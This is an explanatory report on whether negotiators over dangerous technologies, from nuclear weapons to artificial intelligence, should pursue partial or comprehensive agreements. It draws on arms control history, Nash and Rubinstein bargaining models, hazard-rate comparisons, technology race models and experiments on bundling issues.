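# Partial versus comprehensive agreements in bargaining over risky technologies

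## What partial, interim and comprehensive agreements are

States and firms negotiating limits on a dangerous technology can try to settle every issue at once, or settle some now and negotiate the rest later. Governments now face this choice over artificial intelligence, but most past examples involve nuclear weapons. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, listed ten arms control agreements, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to the SALT II treaty of 1979, and observed that many of them banned weapons from places where there were none.

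A comprehensive agreement resolves all the main issues in dispute among all the parties that matter, with no later round of negotiation planned. A partial agreement covers only some of the issues, some of the parties or part of the desired limit. An interim agreement is a partial agreement that the parties intend to keep for a limited time while they negotiate a fuller one. In a package deal, the parties negotiate several issues together and settle none until they can settle all. A package deal can be partial or comprehensive. For example, if two governments trade a limit on missiles for a limit on missile defences but do not limit bombers, their package deal is a partial agreement.

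A deal can be partial in four ways:

- **By issue.** The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.
- **By duration.** The 1972 Interim Agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years.
- **By membership.** The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound only two countries, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out.
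- **By depth of the limit.** The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, where a full ban would have set the cap at zero.

Most real agreements are partial in more than one of these ways. The 1987 treaty also left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

### The bargaining behind a deal

Suppose two states, A and B, are developing the same technology. With no agreement, A gets 30 points a year from it and B gets 10, where a point is any unit of value that both care about. These payoffs are called the disagreement point. Under a full settlement, they would have 100 points a year to share, because each would spend less on keeping up with the other. The surplus, their joint gain over the disagreement point, is 100 − (30 + 10) = 60 points a year.

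A will refuse anything under 30 and B anything under 10, so A's share could lie anywhere from 30 to 90. In 1950, John Nash proposed a way to pick one point in that range. He required that a solution waste nothing, treat identical sides identically, not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and stay the same if someone removes options the sides would not have chosen. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If A gets x, the product is (x − 30)(90 − x), which is largest at x = 60. A gets 60 and B gets 40, so each gains 30 and the product is 900. A split of 70 to 30 would give 40 × 20 = 800.

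The disagreement point strongly affects the split. If A's no-deal payoff rises from 30 to 50, the same rule gives A 70 and B 30, even though the total is still 100 points. So both sides have a reason to keep building while they talk, to improve their no-deal payoffs.

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982 as a game of alternating offers. A proposes a split, B accepts it or waits a round and proposes another, and so on with no fixed end. Gains are worth less the later they come, so the model multiplies them by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each round of waiting. At δ = 0.9, ten points a round later are worth nine now. Suppose the side making the offer can keep v of the 60 points of surplus. The other side could refuse, make the next offer and get v a round later, which is worth δv today. The proposer therefore has to offer δv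 and keeps the rest, so v = 60 − δv, or v = 60/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the proposer gets 31.6 points and the responder 28.4. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches Nash's 30 each.

Patience can matter more than the first move. When the two discount factors differ, the proposer's share of the surplus is (1 − the responder's factor) divided by (1 − the product of the two factors). If A's factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets about 43 of the 60 points when A opens and about 39 when B opens. A government that needs a signature before an election is like B, the less patient side.

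In Rubinstein's model the two sides agree on the first offer, but real negotiations take longer. SALT II, for example, took seven years under three American presidents. This is partly because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. It is also partly because of the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once its position improves.

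Suppose A's research will raise its no-deal payoff from 30 to 70 next year, however the two sides divide the gains now, while B's stays at 10. The surplus will then be only 20, and A will reopen the deal and get 80 to B's 20. B can foresee this, and this year only, it can launch a crash programme that would permanently leave B with 30 points a year and A with 20. Both would prefer a lasting split of 60 for A and 40 for B, but B cannot count on that split lasting. If B gets 40 points this year and 20 in every later year, its discounted average is 22 a year at δ = 0.9. Even if A handed over all 100 points in the first year, B's average would reach only 28, which is less than the 30 it gets from the crash programme. So B launches the programme, and both end up worse off than under a lasting 60 to 40 split. An agreement that halted A's research would prevent this, but one that only divided this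 year's gains would not.

### Why a risky technology is not a pie

Unlike the pie in the example so far, a dangerous technology brings private gains but shared danger. Suppose states A and B can each take one further step with the technology. A step brings 6 points a year to the state that takes it and raises the expected damage from an accident or a war by 4 points a year for each state. If only A takes the step, A gains a net 2 points and B loses 4. If both take it, each gains 6 and loses 8, for a net loss of 2. Each state does better by taking the step whatever the other does, but both are worse off than if neither had taken it.

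The technology also changes during the talks. By Miller's count, between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the SALT negotiations, the American stock of deployed nuclear warheads doubled and the Soviet stock tripled. The numbers that negotiators start from, such as A's 30 and B's 10, may be out of date before the talks end. Barnet (1983), a co-founder of the Institute for Policy Studies in Washington, wanted a moratorium on testing and deployment before the main talks so that weapons development would not outpace the negotiations.

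Compliance is also hard to observe. How much this matters depends on what the other side would do without a limit, as Halperin (1983), in *Arms Control*, illustrated with a conversation from 1968. Morton Halperin, a political scientist then at the Pentagon, was helping to prepare the first American proposal for strategic arms talks. A military officer wanted to exclude missile submarines because the United States could not be certain of catching every Soviet violation. By Halperin's approximate figures, the Soviet Union had nine such submarines and would have fifty in ten years without a limit. Under a freeze, it could add about two before the United States was sure to notice. Excluding submarines would have meant accepting 41 more of them to avoid the risk of two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff eventually dropped the requirement for certainty.

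A state that considers cheating is also uncertain whether it will be caught. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) quoted Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, who thought that a chance of detection somewhat below 50 percent, which American analysts called "low confidence", would still look prohibitive to a Soviet planner.

The shared danger also gives enemies something to agree on. Halperin and the economist Thomas Schelling made this the basis of their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They wrote that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war neither intends, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" for every form of military cooperation between potential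 enemies that serves those ends. They left open whether it would mean fewer weapons, more weapons of some kinds, or the same weapons deployed differently.

This broke with the practice of the time. Since the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, American governments had proposed sweeping disarmament schemes. According to Halperin, these always contained a "joker", usually a demand for inspections so intrusive that Soviet leaders were sure to refuse. In the early 1960s the American and Soviet governments were arguing over whether the first stage of general disarmament should leave each with 2.5 million or 2.1 million troops. When Halperin was asked whether the United States could accept 2.3 million, he looked for the study behind the American figure and found that nobody had done one. Larsen's *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002) dates the change to the mid-1950s,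 when policymakers began to consider limited measures that might gradually build confidence.

### Baby steps and giant steps

Twenty years later, few people were happy with the results. The Senate had not ratified SALT II, and Miller described a serious debate over whether governments had tried to do too much or too little through arms control. In February 1983, the columnist William Safire had named the two camps "baby-steppers" and "giant-steppers". Miller cited an article that the journalist Leslie Gelb published that June for the baby-steppers' case.

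The giant step with the most public support was the nuclear freeze. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed it in 1980 and told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that it had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* (1985) says the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear warheads and the missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them. They would also stop making fissile material for weapons. They could repair what they had or replace it with the same model, and negotiated cuts would follow. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. That November, voters backed versions of the proposal in 25 of 28 state and local ballots. The House passed a heavily amended resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate voted 58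 to 40 to shelve the freeze that October.

Supporters of a broad ban argued that under a limited freeze the two sides would keep competing, perhaps faster, in whatever was still permitted. They also thought a broad ban would be easier to police than a narrow one. If all production has to stop, any sign of production suggests a violation, and inspectors have no quotas to check. If factories may still make battlefield weapons, the whole production chain stays open. Barnet added that a limit on one kind of weapon tends to look as if it favours one side, so wider limits should be more stable.

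Halperin made the argument closest to bargaining theory, that an agreement with several elements lets each side concede on one and gain on another. He also claimed that negotiators had succeeded only with comprehensive agreements, but that depends on what counts as comprehensive. The National Academies classed SALT I and SALT II as partial freezes, and they were also partial by the definitions above, since they bound only two countries and left much out. Halperin's evidence supports package deals but does not show that negotiators can reach a comprehensive settlement.

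The critics who favoured the SALT approach thought a freeze would take years to negotiate, while both sides kept building weapons. Many aircraft can carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs, and someone would have to decide which ones counted. Even defining a heavy bomber had caused trouble in SALT II, because the Soviet Union also used the same types for reconnaissance. The critics' alternative was SALT II, which was signed and awaiting ratification, and they worried that hopes of a quick freeze would reduce support for it. Miller's account of American politics gives their caution some support. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and officials who lose an argument inside the government can continue it in the Senate. But a modest treaty can stall too, as SALT II did.

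The Reagan administration opposed the freeze, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would lock in its lead. It proposed deep cuts instead, to 850 ballistic missiles and 5,000 missile warheads on each side. The physicist Harold Lewis, in *The freeze* (1983), doubted that a freeze had much to do with preventing war, since he saw disputes between nations as the cause of war and weapons as a symptom.

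*The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that campaigners for disarmament often support limited measures, even though they ultimately want more, because they take a long view and see each measure as progress. People who want arms control to stabilise deterrence are warier of partial measures, which they see as missed chances to deal with the whole military problem.

The two camps were also closer than their names suggest. By the strict definition, the freeze was itself partial, because it bound only two countries, left out air defences and anti-submarine warfare, and put off reductions to a later round. According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators working step by step look for the weapons most open to agreement, while freeze negotiators would start by assuming that everything should stop. They would exempt an activity only if they saw no way to stop it or if including it would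 hopelessly complicate the deal. In December 1983 the freeze campaign adopted an interim measure. It asked Congress to suspend funding for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped too, while the two governments negotiated the full freeze. The campaign lost votes as a result, because members of Congress who had backed the general resolution while voting for the new MX missile could no longer do both.

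Neither camp could be right about every offer, because the answer turns on particulars. A negotiator with a partial deal on the table has to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Is disaster more or less likely before a full settlement if the parties sign this deal than if they hold out?
2. Which issues should they settle together, and which can they separate?
3. What will each side have left to trade afterwards?
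4. Where will the competition go once the deal closes off one part of it?
5. Will a first deal make a second more likely?
6. How large should the first step be, and what inspections does it need?
7. Who has to join, how long should the deal last, and how should it end?
8. When is no deal better than this one?

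## Compare the danger with and without the partial deal

A partial deal can make the wait for a full settlement less dangerous, but it can also make the wait longer. A negotiator deciding whether to sign has to weigh these effects against each other. The rule below for weighing them is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that without a deal, disaster has a hazard rate of h, meaning the chance per year that it happens if it has not happened yet. A full settlement has a hazard rate of b. In any short stretch of time, the chances of disaster and settlement are proportional to h and b, so the chance that disaster comes first is h/(h + b).

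Under the partial deal, let the disaster rate be h′ and the rate of reaching a full settlement be a. The chance that disaster comes first is then h′/(h′ + a). The partial deal lowers that chance when

h′/a < h/b.

The table starts from a danger of 4 percent a year and progress of 10 percent a year without a deal. It compares this with three partial deals that halve the danger but slow the talks by different amounts.

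| | Danger per year | Progress per year | Chance that disaster comes first | Chance of disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4% | 10% | 29% | 22% |
| Deal that does not slow the talks | 2% | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| Deal that halves progress | 2% | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| Deal that nearly stops progress | 2% | 2% | 50% | 16% |

A partial deal that halves the danger is worth taking unless it more than halves the rate of progress towards the full deal. If it cut the danger by only a quarter, it would be worth taking only if it slowed progress by no more than a quarter.

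Comparing the danger over a short period can mislead. Over ten years, the deal that nearly stops progress looks better than no deal, because disaster arrives more slowly. No deal looks better after about 19 years, by which time the parties would probably have reached a full settlement if they had held out for one.

Most of the work is estimating the rates. The danger under the deal, h′, may not fall at all if there is substitution, which "Check where the competition will go instead" covers. It also depends on how soon inspectors would notice a breakout, which "Choose the size of the first step and the inspections it needs" covers. "Check what each side will have left to bargain with" and "Judge whether a first deal leads to a second" cover a, and the latter has the historical evidence.

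### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that a settlement ends the danger. Suppose instead that a full settlement still leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster at some later date. The total chance of disaster is then 43 percent without a partial deal and 33 percent with the partial deal that does not slow the talks. The partial deal is still better, by about 10 percentage points instead of 12. The order could change only if the two routes led to settlements of different quality.

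The danger left after a settlement also has to keep shrinking. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that war is eventually certain if its yearly probability never falls, however low it starts. If the yearly probability falls by the same proportion every year, the total probability of war stays below 1. For example, a 1 percent chance that shrinks by a tenth each year adds up to just under 10 percent in total. If a settlement leaves a constant danger, disaster eventually comes with or without the partial deal, and the negotiator should ask which option postpones it longer.

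The second assumption is that the rates stay constant, which is unlikely while the technology is changing. Suppose the danger is 1 percent a year now but will jump to 10 percent in five years if development continues, and the parties make progress at 10 percent a year. The chance of disaster without a deal is then 33 percent, but a negotiator who used today's danger would put it at 9 percent. Now suppose a partial deal would freeze the technology at its present stage and cut the parties' progress to 3 percent a year. The chance of disaster under the deal is 25 percent, so the deal makes disaster less likely, although the negotiator wouldconclude the opposite.

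A deal that slows development without stopping it is harder to assess because it affects two kinds of danger differently. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a technology of a given power in use, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a more powerful one. Slower development adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Suppose the 4 percent danger in the table is half state hazard and half step hazard. Developing at half speed would cut it to 3 percent a year, not 2, and even a complete pause would leave 2 percent. The parties avoid the postponed steps only if they reach a settlement before taking them. Researchers could use the extra time to make later steps safer, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

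Third, the rule covers only the chance of disaster, but states also care about what they give up. The deal that does not slow the talks lowers the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points and lasts a little over eight years on average. Suppose a state loses 10 points of benefits a year under the deal, or 83 in all. It should sign if it counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 points, because the lower risk is then worth 119 points, but not if it counts a disaster as a loss of 500, because the lower risk is then worth only 60.

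Timing can also matter. The deal that halves progress leaves the chance of disaster at 29 percent, the same as no deal, but the average wait before either outcome is 14 years instead of 7. A state that values the years before a possible disaster therefore has a reason to sign, even though the two options tie under the rule.

### If the partial deal collapses

Let c be the rate at which the partial deal collapses, and p the chance of disaster once it has. The overall chance of disaster is then

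(h′ + c × p)/(h′ + a + c).

Suppose the deal that does not slow the talks collapses at a rate of 10 percent a year. If a collapse puts the parties back where they would have been without the deal, p is 29 percent and the overall chance is 22 percent. That 22 percent is a weighted average of the figures for a deal that lasts and for no deal, so this kind of collapse reduces the deal's benefit but cannot make it worse than no deal.

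A bitter collapse can make the partial deal more dangerous than no deal. If the collapse leaves the parties with a danger of 8 percent a year and progress of only 5 percent a year, the chance of disaster after the collapse (p) is 62 percent. The overall chance of disaster is then 37 percent, compared with 29 percent for no deal. With the other rates unchanged, the partial deal is worth signing only if p is below 43 percent.

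Negotiators can sometimes foresee roughly when a deal will fail. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause in artificial intelligence development between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed development would need to reach the frozen frontier. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than at least one country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but the mechanism would apply to any pause during which the means of breaking it keep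 improving. For such a deal, c is low at first and then rises sharply.

### Estimating the danger without a deal

For nuclear weapons, h has to come largely from judgment. Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, within a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year over about twenty years. Hellman's central figure is about twenty times the superforecasters'.

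The break-even rule is less sensitive to this disagreement than it looks. It can also be written h′/h < a/b, so a negotiator needs to know what share of the danger the deal removes, not how large the danger is. The two groups in the survey were much closer on that share. The median expert thought that six measures together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 percent. One of the six was a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The experts expected it to remove 25 percent of the risk on its own, and the superforecasters expected 15 percent. By the rule, such a network would be worth having unless it slowed progress towards a full settlement by at least the same percentage, and it is hard to see why it would. According to the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), respondents attached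 less importance to some better-known proposals, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

The size of h still matters when a deal requires a large sacrifice. If h is 0.05 percent a year, even halving the danger may not justify that sacrifice.

These forecasts describe a world that already has deterrence, hotlines and decades of treaties, so they are a poor guide to a new, unrestrained technology with no record of near misses. Models of technology races cannot give a value for h in that case, but they can show what raises or lowers it.

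### When a laggard deploys too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each round. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Below that level, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster.

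The winner of the race gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between the two states. A disaster gives both −1. Since e is below 1, each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

The laggard's choice is easiest to follow if both states have stopped learning. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and keeps trying to deploy the weaker, safer version. Each attempt has a 45 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. The laggard, at level 1, can build an equally powerful version but understands it less well, so each of its attempts has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the laggard stays out, the leader's attempts will eventually end the race. If it joins in, the two states are equally likely to make the attempt that ends the race.

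The laggard loses 0.05 + 0.45e on average if the leader makes an attempt, and 0.20 if the laggard makes one itself. At e = 0.3, its loss from the leader's attempt is 0.185, so it waits. At e = 0.6, that loss is 0.32, so the laggard makes its own attempt, which raises the chance of disaster in each round from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

In the full model the states keep learning, but a similar condition holds for a range of values of the other risks. The laggard deploys early when enmity, multiplied by the chance that its less advanced version ends the race, exceeds a threshold. A laggard too far behind to have a real chance of ending the race doesn't deploy early, so the danger is low. The danger rises as the laggard becomes capable enough to risk early deployment. If it then catches up, the danger can fall again, because it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. The leader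 may also deploy sooner than it would like, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Sharing safety techniques can raise the overall danger, which makes h′ harder to estimate for a deal that includes it. In one example that Stafford and colleagues computed, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. If the risk is above about 20 percent, they can sustain an arrangement in which neither deploys until the laggard catches up, and then both deploy only the weaker version. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely overall, an effect called risk compensation. Once the states are already deploying their most powerful versions, any further safety improvement lowers the danger. Reducing enmity never raises the danger in the model.

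Stafford and colleagues assumed that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available, so real races could be more dangerous. Their main results held when only the deploying state bore the harm and when more states joined the race. The number of competitors can still matter in other ways. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

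Limited experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the predictions registered in advance, people were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. That result was fragile, and an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted behaviour much more reliably. If states behave the same way, a deal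 that restrains one side may also make the other more cautious.

### What rivals know about each other

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how advanced the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also model the case where states cannot see this. Each state starts with a research capability drawn at random and decides how much performance to give up for safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster.

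How much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, but a 99 percent chance if m is 10. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves a state's odds by more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which neither state knows even its own capability, in which each knows only its own, and in which both capabilities are public. The first kind is never more dangerous than the second, since a state that does not know its own capability has less reason to take risks. Making capabilities public can raise or lower the danger, because two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win.

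In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, closer races are more dangerous, because the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues computed, also with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

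They illustrated the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of that build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, illustrated the danger of disclosure. It showed the American government that a rival was close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to let run slowly.

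These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because nobody measured how decisive either race was, and a larger missile force is not necessarily less safe. The atomic bomb better illustrates the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the American government then spent heavily on building one. It carried out the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

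If a partial deal consists mainly of exchanging information, h′ therefore depends on when the parties sign it. Disclosure should lower the danger early on, when extra effort brings uncertain returns, but could raise it late in a close race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a different kind of information, whether a rival has actually stopped, for competing firms.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

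## Decide which issues to settle together

Two sides seldom care equally about every issue, so they can often get more from a package deal than from separate deals. Suppose getting its way on issue X is worth 10 points to side 1 and 4 to side 2, and the values are reversed on issue Y. If they split each issue evenly, each side gets 5 + 2 = 7 points. If side 1 gives up Y in return for X, each gets 10. This gain comes entirely from their different priorities. If both issues were worth 7 points to both sides, each side would get 7 whether they split the issues or traded them.

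Adding another issue can prevent a deal. Suppose side 1 insists that side 2 also give up a project, Z, which would gain side 1 5 points and lose side 2 15 points. Side 2 can get at most 14 points from X and Y, even if side 1 concedes both, so it will refuse every package that includes Z. Both sides then lose the 10 points they could have had. Side 1 could save the deal only by making up the difference with money or on another issue.

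If side 2 lost only 12 points on Z, a deal that included Z would be possible, but side 1 would have no reason to want it. To keep side 2 from walking away, side 1 would have to give up Y and half of X. Side 1 would be left with 5 points from X and 5 from Z, the same 10 it could get without raising Z, and side 2 would net zero.

### Which issue comes first

Negotiators who cannot discuss everything at once have to choose an order. Fershtman (1990), in *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, modelled two sides that settle two issues one after the other and, as in the example, have opposite priorities. The two sides prefer different orders, which helps to explain why governments bargain over the agenda first. According to Tiedemann (2009), in *One Thing at a Time*, some of the possible gain is lost when the side that moves first opens with the issue it cares about less, which is what that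 side prefers to do in Fershtman's model. If both sides have the same priorities, the order affects only how the gain is divided.

Fershtman's result depends on chance deciding who proposes first on each issue. In Tiedemann's model, the two sides take strict turns instead, and the side that moves first nearly always opens with the issue it values more, so no potential gains are lost. The exceptions arise when both sides are patient, with a discount factor above about 0.82, and have fairly similar priorities.

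The trade is possible because both models assume that nothing takes effect until the sides have settled both issues. In the example of X and Y, with a discount factor of 0.9 per round, side 1 opens by demanding all of X, and side 2 agrees. Side 2 then demands all of Y. If side 1 refuses, it can win at most a tenth of Y, worth 0.4 points, and it has to wait a round for X as well. Refusing is therefore worth at most 0.9 × 10.4, or about 9.4 points, so side 1 accepts and each side gets 10. If X had taken effect at once, side 1 could have fought over Y without delaying its gain from X. Side 2 would have foreseen this and refused to give up X, and the two would have split each issue roughly evenly.

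In this example, settling the issues one at a time even works better than making a single offer on both. A side that proposes a complete package can use the other's impatience to take all of X and about 7 percent of Y. It gets 10.3 points and the other side gets 9.3, an average of 9.8. A government that does not yet know who will propose the first draft should therefore prefer to go issue by issue, as long as nothing takes effect until both issues are settled.

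The discussion so far has assumed that each side knows what the other wants. *The Game of Negotiations* (Busch and Horstmann, 1999) drops that assumption. A buyer and a seller take turns making offers on two goods, either separately or together, and cannot reopen a price once they have agreed on it. Both know what the first good (the "easy" issue) is worth to the buyer, but only the buyer knows whether the value of the second (the "hard" issue) is high or low.

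A buyer who places a low value on a good wants to prove it, because a seller who expects a high value will hold out for a high price. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the agenda can help. Suppose the easy good is worth 10 points to the buyer, the hard good is worth either 6 or 12, and the seller charges half of what it believes each good is worth to the buyer. If the hard good is worth 6 but the seller believes it is worth 12, the buyer would have to pay 6 for it and gain nothing.

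Instead, the buyer overpays for the easy good and leaves the hard one for the next round. A 12-point buyer that copied this would get 0.9 × (12 − 3) = 8.1 points from the hard good, compared with 6 if it had bought immediately, so it would not copy if that meant overpaying by more than 2.1. The 6-point buyer gets 0.9 × (6 − 3) = 2.7 from the hard good, so it can afford to overpay by up to that amount. If it overpays by 2.5, the seller can believe that it values the hard good at only 6.

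When agreements take effect as the sides reach them, the buyer's signal works only if the easy issue comes first. If the sides settled the hard issue first, the seller couldn't use what it had learned, because only the easy issue would remain and everyone already knows what the easy good is worth. When agreements take effect only at the end, delay hurts a high-value buyer more even while the sides are haggling over the easy good, so it doesn't matter which issue is easier. If order matters at all, the larger issue goes first, because it has to be big enough to contain the whole concession. If the buyer would signal under either rule, both sides prefer agreements to take effect as they reach them, since the concession does less harm when the buyer is already enjoying part of the deal.

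Negotiators often give a different reason for starting with easy issues: early successes build trust and momentum. Busch and Horstmann's model, which does not include trust, supports the same order only as a way for one side to show that it needs the remaining deal less than the other side thinks.

### Why negotiators separate issues

If the sides are free to make any offer, most of these models predict that they will bargain over everything together. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, compared package deals with settling issues independently in parallel and with settling them one after another. The negotiators faced deadlines and, in most versions, were unsure of each other's preferences. The package deal was best for each side and was the only procedure that left no joint gain unused. It also took no longer than parallel talks, while sequential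 talks took longer. But every issue in the basic model is a pie worth dividing, so the problem with Z cannot arise.

In *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, Lang and Rosenthal (2001) found that even when the sides know each other's preferences, a side can sensibly make an offer on only some of the issues, and a rule that every offer must cover everything can hurt one side or both. According to Tiedemann, this result relies heavily on nonconcavity, which roughly means that a compromise between two extreme deals can be worse for both sides than tossing a coin between them. Nonconcavity may describe a choice such as whether to build a weapon at all, where half a programme is of little use, but it is less plausible for missile numbers.

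Private information gives a more general reason to separate issues. In *All in good time* (Heifetz and Ponsati, 2007), bargainers can propose to discuss one issue or a bundle whenever they like, and they may well choose to go issue by issue. Separating the issues protects a good deal on one from a bad deal on another when neither side can be sure in advance that the bad deal would bring no gain. In the example, side 1 may not know that side 2 loses 15 points from Z, not 5, and side 2 has a reason to exaggerate the loss either way.

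Separate talks also keep a hard issue from delaying an easy one. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the trade of X for Y is worth 10 points to each side today but only 5.9 if it waits five years for agreement on something else. An even split today, at 7 points each, would be better than waiting for the trade if the wait is longer than a little over three years. This comparison counts only the benefits lost to delay and leaves out the danger in the meantime.

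### Experiments on bundling

Bargaining over everything together can help the sides discover which issues are worth including. Suppose a buyer values each of three items at 50, and they cost the seller 40, 90 and 40. Trading only the two cheaper items would create a total gain of 20. If both sides know that total, the buyer can offer 30 for any one item, 80 for any two or 130 for all three, and let the seller choose. Each option leaves the buyer exactly 20. The seller would break even by selling the two cheaper items and lose money on any other sale, so a slightly higher price would give it a reason to sell those two. The buyer doesn't need to know what each item costs the seller. With separate offers, the buyer would have to offer 50 for each item to be sure of making every worthwhile trade, and would keep none of the gain.

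The economist Matthew Jackson and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020. If the total gain is common knowledge and the sides can bundle the issues, they realise all of it immediately. If they cannot bundle the issues, they always risk losing some of the gain.

*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) tested the theorem on 930 people at the University of Valencia, 510 of them in the main experiment. A buyer and a seller bargained by computer over three items, with values and costs drawn at random between 0 and 33, so about half the items were worth trading. They could make, accept or withdraw price offers at any time but could not chat. After the first minute, the talks had a 4 percent chance of breaking down every ten seconds. Some pairs could make offers on any combination of items, while others had to price each item separately. The pairs also differed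 in what they knew about each other.

The table shows how often they traded items that had something to gain. A small gain means 8 points or less.

| What the pair knew | Offers allowed | Items with a small gain | All items with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own values | Either kind | 57% | 76% |
| Also the total gain | One item at a time | 54% | 72% |
| Also the total gain | Bundles | 72% | 79% |
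| Everything | Either kind | 81% | 82% |

Bundling clearly helped only pairs who knew how much there was to gain in total but not which items the gains would come from. The whole benefit came from negotiations with at least two items worth trading. Bundling made no significant difference for pairs who knew only their own values or for pairs who knew everything. Governments are often closer to the pairs who knew only their own values, since each has reasons to hide what a weapon is worth to it, and the results for those pairs don't support negotiating a package.

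More information also made pairs less likely to trade items that offered large gains. When the gain was more than 15 points, pairs who knew only their own values traded the item 91 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for pairs who knew everything. People who could see that the gain was large took more risks to get a bigger share of it, and disagreed over what was fair. Those who knew the total also demanded a larger share of it when items were bundled, with an average of 52 percent for a single item, 61 percent for two and 78 percent for all three.

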